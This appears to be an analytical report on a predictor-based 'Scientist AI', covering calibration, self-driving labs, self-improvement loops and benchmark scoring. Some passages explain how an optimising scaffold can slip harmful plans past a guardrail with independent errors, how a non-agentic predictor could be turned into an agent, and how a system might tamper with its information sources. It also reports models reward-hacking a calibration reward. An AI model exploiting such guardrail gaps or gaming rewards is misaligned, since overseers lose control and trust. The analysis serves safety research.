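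A second lemma provides a partial check, since it should lead to the same probability for the claim. Suppose the Predictor gives another lemma a 50% chance, and gives the claim an 80% chance if that lemma is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The claim then has a 60% chance, which contradicts the 87.5% from the first lemma. The scaffold could use the size of such disagreements as a rough measure of the Predictor's computational error, which the current design cannot report. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the same mistake could affect every lemma.

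Averaging over a lemma also doesn't establish whether it is true. If Lean verifies a proof of the first lemma, the probability of the claim rises to 95%. If someone disproves the lemma, the probability falls to 20%. The 87.5% is a weighted average of those two probabilities, so the Explainer makes the answer more consistent but does not resolve the doubt about the lemma. A user who needs a sharper answer needs a calculation that settles whether the lemma is true.

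The scaffold can calculate the average exactly with one lemma, but 30 true-or-false statements have over a billion combinations, so the Explainer has to work from a sample. If the scaffold used sampling in the example above, each sample would give either 95% or 20%. The average of ten samples would typically be off by about seven percentage points, and the average of 100 by about two. Returns diminish here too, because each tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many samples. The guardrail example needed estimates accurate to 0.025 percentage points, which would take about 800,000 samples with this much spread.

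The Explainer is also used during training. When the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer has to include the claim being true as one possible explanation, so that the Predictor learns to estimate facts that nobody observed directly. If this training makes the Predictor's direct answers more consistent, the Explainer will have less to correct when a user asks a question. LawZero doesn't appear to have published measurements of either effect. The closest experimental evidence comes from Damani and colleagues, whose calibration reward made a model less likely to be highly confident in contradictory answers when it reasoned through the same question several times.

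### Reasoning models as evidence of demand

If customers choose longer reasoning, that would give some support to the worry that a predictor with little computation can't compete. Longer reasoning costs more and takes more time, so customers who choose it presumably want better answers than a single pass gives. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because prices, usage shares and default settings can each reflect something other than a preference for better answers.

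Prices show what reasoning costs, but not how many people choose it. Artificial Analysis lists the same token price for Grok 4.3, $0.64 per million, at all four effort settings, one of which uses no reasoning, so customers pay more for longer reasoning only because it uses more tokens. Since the developer still finds it worthwhile to sell a version that doesn't reason, some customers must prefer a fast or cheap answer. Artificial Analysis also reports that Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task on the general index in July 2026 and $2.59 per task on an index of coding-agent work. These are benchmark costs, so they would be evidence of demand only alongside records of what customers bought.

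Measuring usage by share of tokens can overstate how often people use reasoning models, because these models write more per answer. If one request in ten goes to a reasoning model that produces ten times as many tokens per answer as an ordinary model, the reasoning model accounts for 53% of all tokens but only 10% of requests.

Many people never change a default setting, so if a company turns reasoning on for everyone, heavy use of reasoning mostly shows what the company expected people to like. A low default could equally mean the company wants to save computing power.

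Even if customers choose reasoning deliberately, they may want it mainly for programming. A programmer can check the result of longer reasoning at once by running the code. Longer reasoning about whether a molecule binds produces another uncertain estimate, which the chemist still has to test with an assay. High demand from programmers would therefore be weak evidence of what chemists would pay for longer reasoning.

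Low prices could also inflate demand. Someone with a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra for a longer answer, so they have little reason to choose a shorter one. A company may also sell reasoning for less than it costs to win customers, and use could fall if the price rose. Newer models often both reason and have better training, so some customers may choose them for the training rather than the reasoning.

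A better test would be to offer scientists one model at two effort settings, charge them the full cost of each, and record which they choose for questions that no one can quickly check.

Customers can also want longer reasoning without wanting an agent. A chemist who pays for twenty minutes of reasoning about a molecule gets an answer and still decides whether to order the assay. The Scientist AI could offer the same service, because its design sets no limit on how long the Explainer and Predictor may calculate. Agents offer finished work, such as a tested program or a completed experiment, so developers' revenue from agents is better evidence of demand for action. The two kinds of demand are hard to separate in coding, where a customer who selects high effort may pay for both longer reasoning and a series of actions on the same bill.

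## Trials of loops that chain uncertain answers into a search

A chemist who needs one good compound can list some candidates, use a predictor to estimate how likely each is to bind, test the most promising, give the results to the predictor and get new estimates. This search can find a compound that binds even if no single prediction is close to certain.

### How weak answers add up

Suppose that each candidate has a 10% chance of binding and that the tests are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* tests succeeds is

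$$1-0.9^n,$$

which reaches 90% at 22 tests. A chemist who stops at the first success would need only about nine tests on average. If each candidate had a 1% chance, it would take 230 tests to reach 90%. A predictor that picks out a group of compounds at 10% from a library where 1% bind can therefore save about 200 tests without giving a confident answer about any of them.

The calculation fails if the predictions share an error. Suppose all 22 candidates belong to one chemical family. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the predictor is wrong about the family and no member binds, and a 50% chance that each member has a 20% chance of binding. Each candidate still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success in 22 tests drops to just under 50%. More tests within the family can't raise it above 50%. Testing one candidate from each of 22 unrelated families would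 bring the chance back to 90%.

Feeding the results back to the predictor also helps. After ten failures, the chance that the family contains any binders is down to about 10%, so the next member has only about a 2% chance of binding. A predictor that receives those results can point the chemist to another family. Without them, it will keep giving each member a 10% chance of binding.

### Automated laboratories

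In an automated or "self-driving" laboratory, software picks an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to pick the next one. The software usually chooses by Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the outcome of each untried recipe and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and a fixed formula uses both to select a recipe.

One common formula is expected improvement. Suppose the best yield so far is 80%. The model predicts 81% for recipe A, with a standard error of one point, and 75% for recipe B, with a standard error of ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, A has an 84% chance of beating the record and B has a 31% chance. But A would probably beat it by very little. If failures count as zero, A improves the record by 1.1 points on average and B by 2.0, so the laboratory tests B, whereas it would have tested A if it had used only the predicted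 yields.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed how many experiments such methods save in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*. They divided the number of experiments a comparison method needs to reach a given result by the number the self-driving lab needs. The median ratio was 6, and the range was 1.3 to 100.

| Goal | Compared with | Ratio | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light output of quantum dots | Evenly spread sample | 37.5 | New experiments |
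| Toughness of a structure | Grid of designs | 18 | New experiments |
| Optical response of nanoparticles | Random choice | 10 | New experiments |
| Stability of a film | Grid of recipes | 2.5 | New experiments |
| Conductivity and processing temperature of a film | Random choice | 100 | Earlier experiments |
| Best temperature for a synthesis | Human experts | 1.3 | Simulation |

These ratios probably overstate the method's advantage. Only seven of the 33 in the review come from new experiments, and the most common comparison is with random choice, which is a weak baseline. Only two compare a method with people. Both ratios are 1.3, and in one of them the method that beat the people was random search. Only about 40% of the 111 studies of self-driving laboratories in the review reported any benchmark, and a laboratory with disappointing results has less reason to publish one.

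The advantage tends to grow with the number of settings the laboratory can adjust. It peaks after about 10 to 20 experiments per setting, and then random search starts to catch up.

Cheap early measurements can save more time. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) tests an optimiser that acts on intermediate results instead of waiting for the final measurement. Over a wide range of scenarios, this optimiser found good solutions substantially faster than one that waited, and its final solutions were better.

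### AutoDiscovery's search for surprises

Bayesian optimisation needs a number to maximise, such as yield, but scientists exploring a new dataset may not know what they are looking for. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system that looks for surprising patterns instead. Its loop has five steps:

1. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the dataset.
2. The scaffold asks a language model several times whether the hypothesis is true, and uses the share of "true" answers to estimate the model's belief.
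3. The system writes and runs a program that tests the hypothesis on the data.
4. The scaffold shows the model the result and asks again.
5. If the belief has crossed 50%, the hypothesis counts as a "surprisal", and the search favours follow-ups to it.

The search also reserves some effort for lines of inquiry it has barely tried. With 500 tests on each of 21 datasets, it found 5–29% more surprisals than simpler searches, such as one that always followed up the best result so far, and it did best on 17 of the 21 datasets.

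A surprising result may still be a fluke. If all 500 hypotheses about a dataset were false and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 25 would look true by chance, and a search for surprises would favour them. Reviewers found that about 98% of a sample of experiments were valid and correctly programmed, but such experiments can still produce flukes.

The original system also counts some discoveries more than once. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that large lakes have fewer fish species than small ones, and the data raise this to 90%. The search then tests whether the very largest lakes have fewer species. If the model's estimate for this hypothesis leaves out the first result, it may again rise from 30% to 90%, and the system counts a second surprise. With the first result included, the estimate may start at 80%, and the second test adds little.

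Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, call the first measure static surprisal, because it always starts from the model's original belief. Non-stationary surprisal starts from the model's belief after it has seen earlier results. In this study, a change of at least 0.3 counts as a surprisal.

Runs of 200 tests produced about 85 static surprisals on average. When the scaffold gave the model the 25 most similar earlier results before each question, about 53 remained. The paper calls the 37.5% difference the share of static surprisals that were spurious. This is a net figure. Of the original surprisals, 53.5% disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, apparently because the earlier results sometimes misled the model. Human experts judged that earlier discoveries were relevant to a smaller share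 of the surprisals, 30% of 44 in neuroscience and 25% of 32 in social science.

Rewarding the search for finding non-stationary surprisals made almost no difference, because the system still picked at random among the hypotheses it had proposed at each point. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed the system to skip a hypothesis if earlier results have moved the model's belief by more than 0.2, prefer hypotheses unlike those already tested, and drop near-duplicates. Over 500 tests, the new version found 30.62% more non-stationary surprisals than the original search, or about 41 more. Dropping duplicates from the original search achieved about half of that gain.

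The same model's beliefs guide and score this search, so a scientist might not find the extra surprisals unexpected. But the study shows that a scaffold can improve a search by passing on earlier results, without retraining the model. More reasoning helped less, with diminishing returns at higher settings, so the researchers used a low reasoning effort.

### Loops in which the model judges itself

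AutoDiscovery has a kind of verifier, a program that tests each hypothesis on real data. In their 2025 study, Agarwal and colleagues also ran the search with the model's own opinions as the reward. People with advanced degrees in science and technology then rated the hypotheses that each version found on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
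|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief after a test on data | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's opinion of how surprising it was | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's opinion of how interesting it was | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's opinion of how useful it was | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Testing on data made a very large difference to how surprising the results were, but none to how interesting or useful people found them. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure this way. Surprise was the only one of the three that people could judge clearly, and the model's direct opinion was the worst guide to it.

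A loop without a verifier adds no new facts. It can correct slips in the model's reasoning, as longer reasoning does, but it can't resolve uncertainty caused by missing data. Verifiers differ in reliability. Lean's kernel settles whether a formal proof is valid, an assay occasionally gives a wrong result, and the result of a short test may be mostly luck.

### The optimiser's curse

When a search picks the candidate with the best of many noisy scores, the winner is usually a good candidate that also got lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true value. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse or the winner's curse.

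The size of the effect depends on how much the candidates really differ. Let *s* be the standard deviation of their true values and *e* the standard deviation of the errors in their scores. If both follow bell curves and the errors are independent, the best-scoring of *K* candidates overstates its value by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average size of the largest of *K* draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Suppose that sixteen candidates differ by five points and the errors are also five points. The winner will appear to be about 12.5 points above average but will really be only 6.3 above. Using four times as many test items would halve the errors and reduce the overstatement to about two points.

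Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small test. They also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. In their main study, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high with a 16-question test and 1 to 5 points too high with a 256-question test.

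Two published prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, also produced scores that overstated the gain, by up to 26 and 7 points respectively with 16 validation questions. Evolutionary programs that rewrite code face the same risk because they too keep whatever scores best on a limited set of tests. Hu and Tang cite an audit in which evolved agent programs did not consistently outperform using the same budget for more computation per question.

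In theory, a system can get steadily worse while its measured scores suggest steady progress. Suppose that every proposed change lowers true performance by one point and the measurement errors are five points. The best-scoring of four proposals will look like an improvement in about 89% of rounds, so after ten rounds the system will be about nine points worse. Most of the proposals in Hu and Tang's early runs were harmful. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% improved on the current version. But the decline in performance in those runs did not recur in the main study, possibly because the loop reused the same questions. A version that got a lucky score on those questions is hard to beat, which blocks bad changes as well as some good ones.

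Shared errors also affect these loops. If the current version happens to do badly on the test questions, all four rewrites look better against it than they really are. The error doesn't change which rewrite scores highest, but it can make the loop accept a rewrite that is worse than the current version. Proposing 100 rewrites instead of four wouldn't reduce the error, because the loop would compare all of them with the same score.

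### Why an exact posterior would escape the curse

The curse arises because a raw score leaves out what was already likely before the test. A posterior combines that with the score. In the example with sixteen candidates, the posterior estimate of the winner's lead would be half the apparent 12.5 points, which is correct on average.

The general argument is short. Write $v_k$ for the true value of candidate *k* and $m_k$ for its expected value given all the data. The search picks a winner, *w*, by looking at the data, so once the data are fixed, so is the winner. Its expected value is then $m_w$, and

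$$\mathbb{E}[v_w-m_w]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[v_w\mid\text{data}]-m_w\,\big]=0.$$

Picking the highest estimate therefore introduces no bias, however many candidates the search considers. The same holds for probabilities. If an exact posterior gives the top-ranked compound a 30% chance of binding, the chance is still 30% after a chemist picks it for ranking first. But this depends on the prior being right. If the prior is too optimistic about a whole chemical family, the posterior will be too.

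A merely calibrated predictor also avoids the curse if the candidates are independent and come from the kind of questions on which it is calibrated. A search tends to break that condition because it keeps generating candidates with unusually high scores. The Scientist AI's Predictor only approximates the posterior, so it will overrate a disproportionate share of the candidates at the top of a long list.

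Removing the bias in the winners' measured advantages doesn't always lead to a better result. When Hu and Tang shrank these advantages towards the average, their mean came within 0.6 points of the mean on the held-out questions. Without shrinking, the gap was 5.0 points on 16-question tests. Estimates of the correction's size from a single run were still imprecise. But loops that used such corrections to decide which changes to accept did no better over whole runs than loops that kept whatever scored highest. The main gain for the Scientist AI would therefore be a more accurate estimate of how good the winner is.

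### Where agency enters

An automated laboratory already does agentic computation, because it chooses experiments to reach a goal and adapts to the results. Most such laboratories pose little danger, since their software models and controls only a few settings. A loop built around a general predictor doesn't have those limits.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident. The user would repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have ordinary code carry out the answers. Each answer could be honest, because the goal comes from the questions. Feeding new observations back in could also make the system aware of its own situation. To avoid such loops, the design gives the system no memory of earlier queries.

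The same paper nevertheless proposes a research loop. A separate neural network suggests experiments that would help decide between the Scientist AI's candidate theories. The guardrail screens these suggestions for danger, and people perform or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. Training the network requires no real experiments, because the system assumes that one theory is true, simulates a result, and calculates how much that result would reveal.

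This loop also has a goal, which is to learn as much as possible about the theories. It is safer than the agent in the warning mainly because people carry out the experiments. The paper notes that even a system with the goal of gaining information might try to tamper with its sources. The paper suggests guarding against this by asking only about a hypothetical world in which the system's computations lie outside the experiment.

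The 2026 paper allows more, because it lets audited scaffold code act without a person. Bengio and colleagues require that tool results reach the Predictor only as evidence, and they add two conditions in Appendix C.1. Any new document must first go through the step that separates facts from claims. If a trained component chooses which tools to call, its success must be measured by the Predictor's accuracy, not by any effect on the world.

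These rules clearly permit the kind of belief updating that Agarwal and colleagues tested in 2026, in which the model received earlier results as context. They are less clear about laboratory experiments. The appendix allows a tool only if it reduces the approximation error on the current question. A simulation does that by bringing the answer closer to the posterior, but an assay supplies new data and so changes the posterior itself. The appendix responds to an objection about the need to run experiments, so the rule is presumably meant to allow them, but its wording doesn't make this explicit.

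### Does audited code keep the system safe?

The safety claim about the Predictor should still hold in such a loop, because the theorem is about how training selects a Predictor, and results that arrive later as context don't affect that training. They can enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

The claim doesn't extend to the whole system, because the 2026 paper explicitly leaves out the safety of agentic scaffolds built on the Predictor. Its theorem covers only harms that need many coordinated errors, such as the 10,000 wrong approvals in the chatbot example, but a search for a plan may need only one wrong approval to cause harm.

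Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, with independent errors, and a scaffold proposes 500 harmful plans among thousands of others. On average, five harmful plans will get through, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If harmful plans also achieve the scaffold's goal best, the scaffold will choose one of those that got through. The search therefore selects for the guardrail's errors even though nothing in training coordinated them, which is an example of the optimiser's curse applied to estimates of harm.

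Developers could reduce this risk by having the scaffold stop and call a person whenever the guardrail rejects a plan. The chance that a harmful plan gets through before the first rejection would then be about 1%. But the scaffold would interrupt people often, because guardrails also reject many harmless plans.

Auditing the code helps only if the code limits what the system can do. AutoDiscovery's scaffold uses a fixed, easily read table to determine which component runs next. But one component writes programs and another runs them, with up to six attempts at each program, and the system can install new software packages. An auditor who had approved the table would still not know what any of those programs did. If an automated laboratory can choose only from a fixed list of recipes, an auditor can check every recipe in advance. Audited scaffolds therefore look much more convincing for narrow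 searches than for open-ended research.

### A person in the loop

Keeping a person in the loop needn't sacrifice the savings that automated laboratories report. The median ratio of 6 counts experiments, not hours, so a chemist who carried out the optimiser's choices by hand would save just as many experiments. The cost is delay, which depends on how long each test takes:

- If an assay takes a week, an hour of human review adds less than 1% to the time.
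- If a robot can run an experiment every hour, it can do 24 a day. A chemist who has to approve each one during an eight-hour day reduces this to about eight.
- If a person spent five minutes on each of AutoDiscovery's 500 tests, the review would take about 42 hours.

Approving experiments in batches saves time, but the later experiments in a batch can't make use of the earlier results.

People are also useful at the start of a search. Adesiji and colleagues describe a contest in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each used data from earlier experiments to try to maximise a reaction's yield. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser had overtaken them, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. A laboratory could therefore let chemists rule out materials and conditions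 and choose the first few experiments, then leave the rest to the optimiser.

The contest tested how well people choose experiments, not how well they notice dangerous ones. A reviewer who knows that the optimiser usually chooses better may get into the habit of approving whatever it suggests. Commercial pressure to remove the reviewer will probably be strongest in fast computational loops like AutoDiscovery's, where review adds the most delay and the code is hardest to audit in advance.

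## Experiments on how people and benchmarks treat uncertain answers

A probability can improve a decision only if the person receiving it understands it and has another option when it is low. Experiments on weather forecasts suggest that people can use numerical probabilities well. The results are less encouraging for vague wording, which chatbots usually use to express doubt.

### Probabilities in weather forecasts

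Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, had people use forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to salt roads. When the forecasts included uncertainty, participants made better decisions and forecast errors did less harm.

The cost-loss model shows how this can happen. If salting a road costs an eighth of what an icy road would cost, a manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 12.5%. A manager who is told only that the forecast low is 1°C has no reason to salt, but should salt if the forecast also gives a 20% chance of freezing.

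Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that numbers such as "30% chance" increase people's trust in a forecast and help them tell which situations call for precautions. She adds that these benefits don't depend on higher education, but that the format has to suit the decision and the way people process information. In an experiment with ice-thickness forecasts, experts made more economically rational decisions than non-experts, but no way of presenting the uncertainty consistently led to better decisions.

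Weather is a favourable case because road managers find out the next morning whether the road froze. Over a winter, they can learn how far to trust a 20% forecast. A chemist may wait weeks for an assay, and a mathematician years for a proof.

### How people read cautious phrases

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase it began with. The task was simulated trivia and used no real model outputs.

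| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But changing "pretty sure" to "quite sure" raised reliance by 40 percentage points. People almost never relied on an answer that began "I'm not 100% sure", though someone who is 99% sure could truthfully say that. If a scaffold translated the Predictor's probabilities into such phrases, the choice of adverb could affect reliance more than the probability does.

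According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that statements like "I'm not sure, but..." affect trust and reliance, and that the effects depend heavily on the exact wording.

### Better judgment of the model, but no better answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed real model outputs to 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw trivia questions, while others saw multiple-choice exam questions and then also chose an answer themselves.

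When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that was missing from the explanations.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction for each phrase. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

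The researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. With these, participants judged the model's reliability more accurately, but their own answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

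The task explains much of this result. Participants had to choose one of four options, and most knew too little to improve on the model's answer. Suppose the model gives option A a 40% chance and each of the others 20%. A participant with no other knowledge should choose A, and would do so even if the model gave only its answer, so the probability has no value for that decision. A chemist who sees the same 40% can order an assay or pick another compound. Scientists usually have such alternatives, so the lack of improvement in this experiment is weak evidence about them.

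### When a display of doubt reduces checking

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared three ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty: for individual tokens, for relations within the answer, and for the answer as a whole. Participants could click on links and search the web.

| Level of the display | Effect on users |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Agreed with the AI more often, without getting better at detecting errors |
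| Relations | Checked outside sources less, and were less confident in their own final answers |
| Whole answer | Were less confident in their own final answers |

People who saw the relation-level display also said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, but they didn't agree with the AI more often. They seem to have used the display instead of checking.

Checking answers less would save time if the displayed uncertainty were accurate. But Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, and most overconfident on hard tasks. A scientist who relied on the models' stated confidence would tend to check too little on hard questions.

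### Do people prefer the answers that help them less?

The experiments don't establish that users will choose an AI that sounds sure over one that expresses uncertainty, though critics of uncertain answers could predict this even if they accept that probabilities improve decisions. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much people trusted each explanation, but didn't ask which ones they preferred or would use again.

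Their paper does offer indirect support. It suggests that models may sound too sure because developers train them on answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Another possible cause it gives is that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes an explanation to fit. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests something similar about the confidence that models report.

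In other studies, people liked information about uncertainty when it helped them. Numerical uncertainty made weather forecasts more useful and more trusted. *When Should I Trust This?* also describes an experiment in which an AI tool highlighted the parts of a program that were likely to need editing. Programmers finished faster with the highlights and preferred having them. People may dislike doubt mainly when they can't act on it. Programmers could use the highlights to decide where to look next, but a trivia player can't do anything with "I'm not sure."

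Most of the experiments with language models used general knowledge questions, short sessions and participants with no special expertise. Steyvers and colleagues used three fixed phrases and never showed participants a calibrated probability. A better test for the Scientist AI would give one group of chemists calibrated probabilities and another group yes-or-no verdicts from the same predictor. To measure benefit and preference separately, researchers could count the binders each group finds over several months, then ask the chemists which version they want to keep.

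### Why guessing pays on most benchmarks

Developers also compare models on benchmarks, most of which give no credit for admitting doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likens models to students taking an exam. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

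The paper proposes choosing a confidence threshold, *t*, and stating in the question that an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being correct then earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, an error costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say "I don't know" and score zero.

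| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Error costs 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Error costs 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Error costs 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but a grader following its instructions could still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

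A Predictor wouldn't necessarily do badly on such tests. On a multiple-choice question, the scaffold could query the Predictor for the probability of each option and submit the highest, even if that was only 30%. The Predictor would lose marks only if it gave a wrong option the highest probability, or if the scaffold reported "unknown". This kind of grading rewards guessing, but doesn't by itself favour agents. SWE-bench is harder for a Predictor because the task is to write a working change to a program, so something else would have to propose changes for the Predictor to judge.

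### How penalties change the rankings

The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last two rows show the paper's figures with the penalties applied.

| Result per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0 | 20.6 |
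| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone. GPT-5-mini scores much higher with any substantial penalty for errors, although both would do better by declining every question. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it declined to guess. When both models were asked for their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

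The paper also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject the method. With a penalty of one point per error, however, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 28 points per 100 questions. When the questions stated the penalty, the method helped all four models. Without the method, all four still scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, so stating it didn't fully correct their overconfidence.

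### Benchmarks that penalise errors

The most prominent benchmark that penalizes wrong answers seems to be *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and declining to answer 0, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. When it launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

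The penalty put Claude 4.1 Opus first, with a score of 4.8, ahead of Grok 4, the most accurate model at the time. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13, mainly because of its high accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly but gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest instead of declining to answer.

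By September 2026, scores were much higher and the penalty had less effect on which model led. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43, while Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. A month earlier, Claude Fable 5 was first in both score and accuracy.

A separate ranking compares how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining when they don't answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get a rate this low by declining almost every question, just as a predictor that always answers 50% passes the test for epistemic caution.

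Other tests also penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which subtracts a point for each error. A legal benchmark from Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

A penalty for wrong answers has less influence when the test that applies it is only one part of a combined score. AA-Omniscience was one of ten tests in version 4.2 of Artificial Analysis' general index. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the index even though its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience had risen by 14 points to 50%. Developers can therefore top a leading index with a model that guesses more than its predecessor.

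### One penalty doesn't suit every user

AA-Omniscience's penalty of one point for a wrong answer suits a user who wants an answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. The laboratory in the earlier drug screen has a threshold of 2%, so if it asked a model to name a compound that binds, a candidate with a 10% chance would be worth testing. Under AA-Omniscience's scoring, the same suggestion would lose 0.8 points on average, so a model trained for that score would learn to withhold it.

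Training with a fixed penalty has the same limitation. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty gives only one balance between answering and abstaining. The paper instead trains a model to follow whatever threshold the user states, but as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, real users rarely state one.

If a model gives a probability with its answer, each user can apply their own threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to grade such a model. For each threshold *t*, rescale the points so that a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, an error costs *t*, and abstaining earns zero. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A user who acts only when the stated probability *q* is above *t* then gets *c* − *t* for every threshold below *q*, and nothing for the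 rest. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives

$$2\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = 2qc-q^2 = c-(q-c)^2.$$

Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a model to state its confidence honestly. Some other formulas can reward deliberate wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that this happened in practice, with models learning to abstain on purpose where an abstention counted as a wrong answer.

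A benchmark that used this formula would give a Predictor credit for an informative 10% instead of counting it as a failure to answer. But this average, like the Brier skill score, weights all thresholds equally, so a benchmark for drug screening would need to weight low thresholds more heavily.

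## What developers build and sell

Both benchmarks and paying customers affect what developers build. Customers who find probabilities too uncertain to use may turn to agents instead. That could help explain why agents have spread since 2025, but a simpler possible reason is that agents do customers' work for them.

### Why a tool might lose to an agent

The argument is older than the Scientist AI. Around 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a "tool". *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his critique, which uses Google Maps as an example. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result.

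In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents. His first reason is economic. As an AI gets better, its user gains more by removing the person who approves its work. Suppose an AI needs nine hours for a task and a person needs one hour to approve the result. Removing the person makes the process 11% faster. If a later AI needs only one hour, removing the person doubles the speed.

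This only works if the person is a large part of the delay. In high-speed share trading, Gwern's example, if a person accounts for half of the delay, speeding up everything else can never more than double the system's speed. In a drug project that waits a week for each assay, an hour of review makes almost no difference, however fast the AI is.

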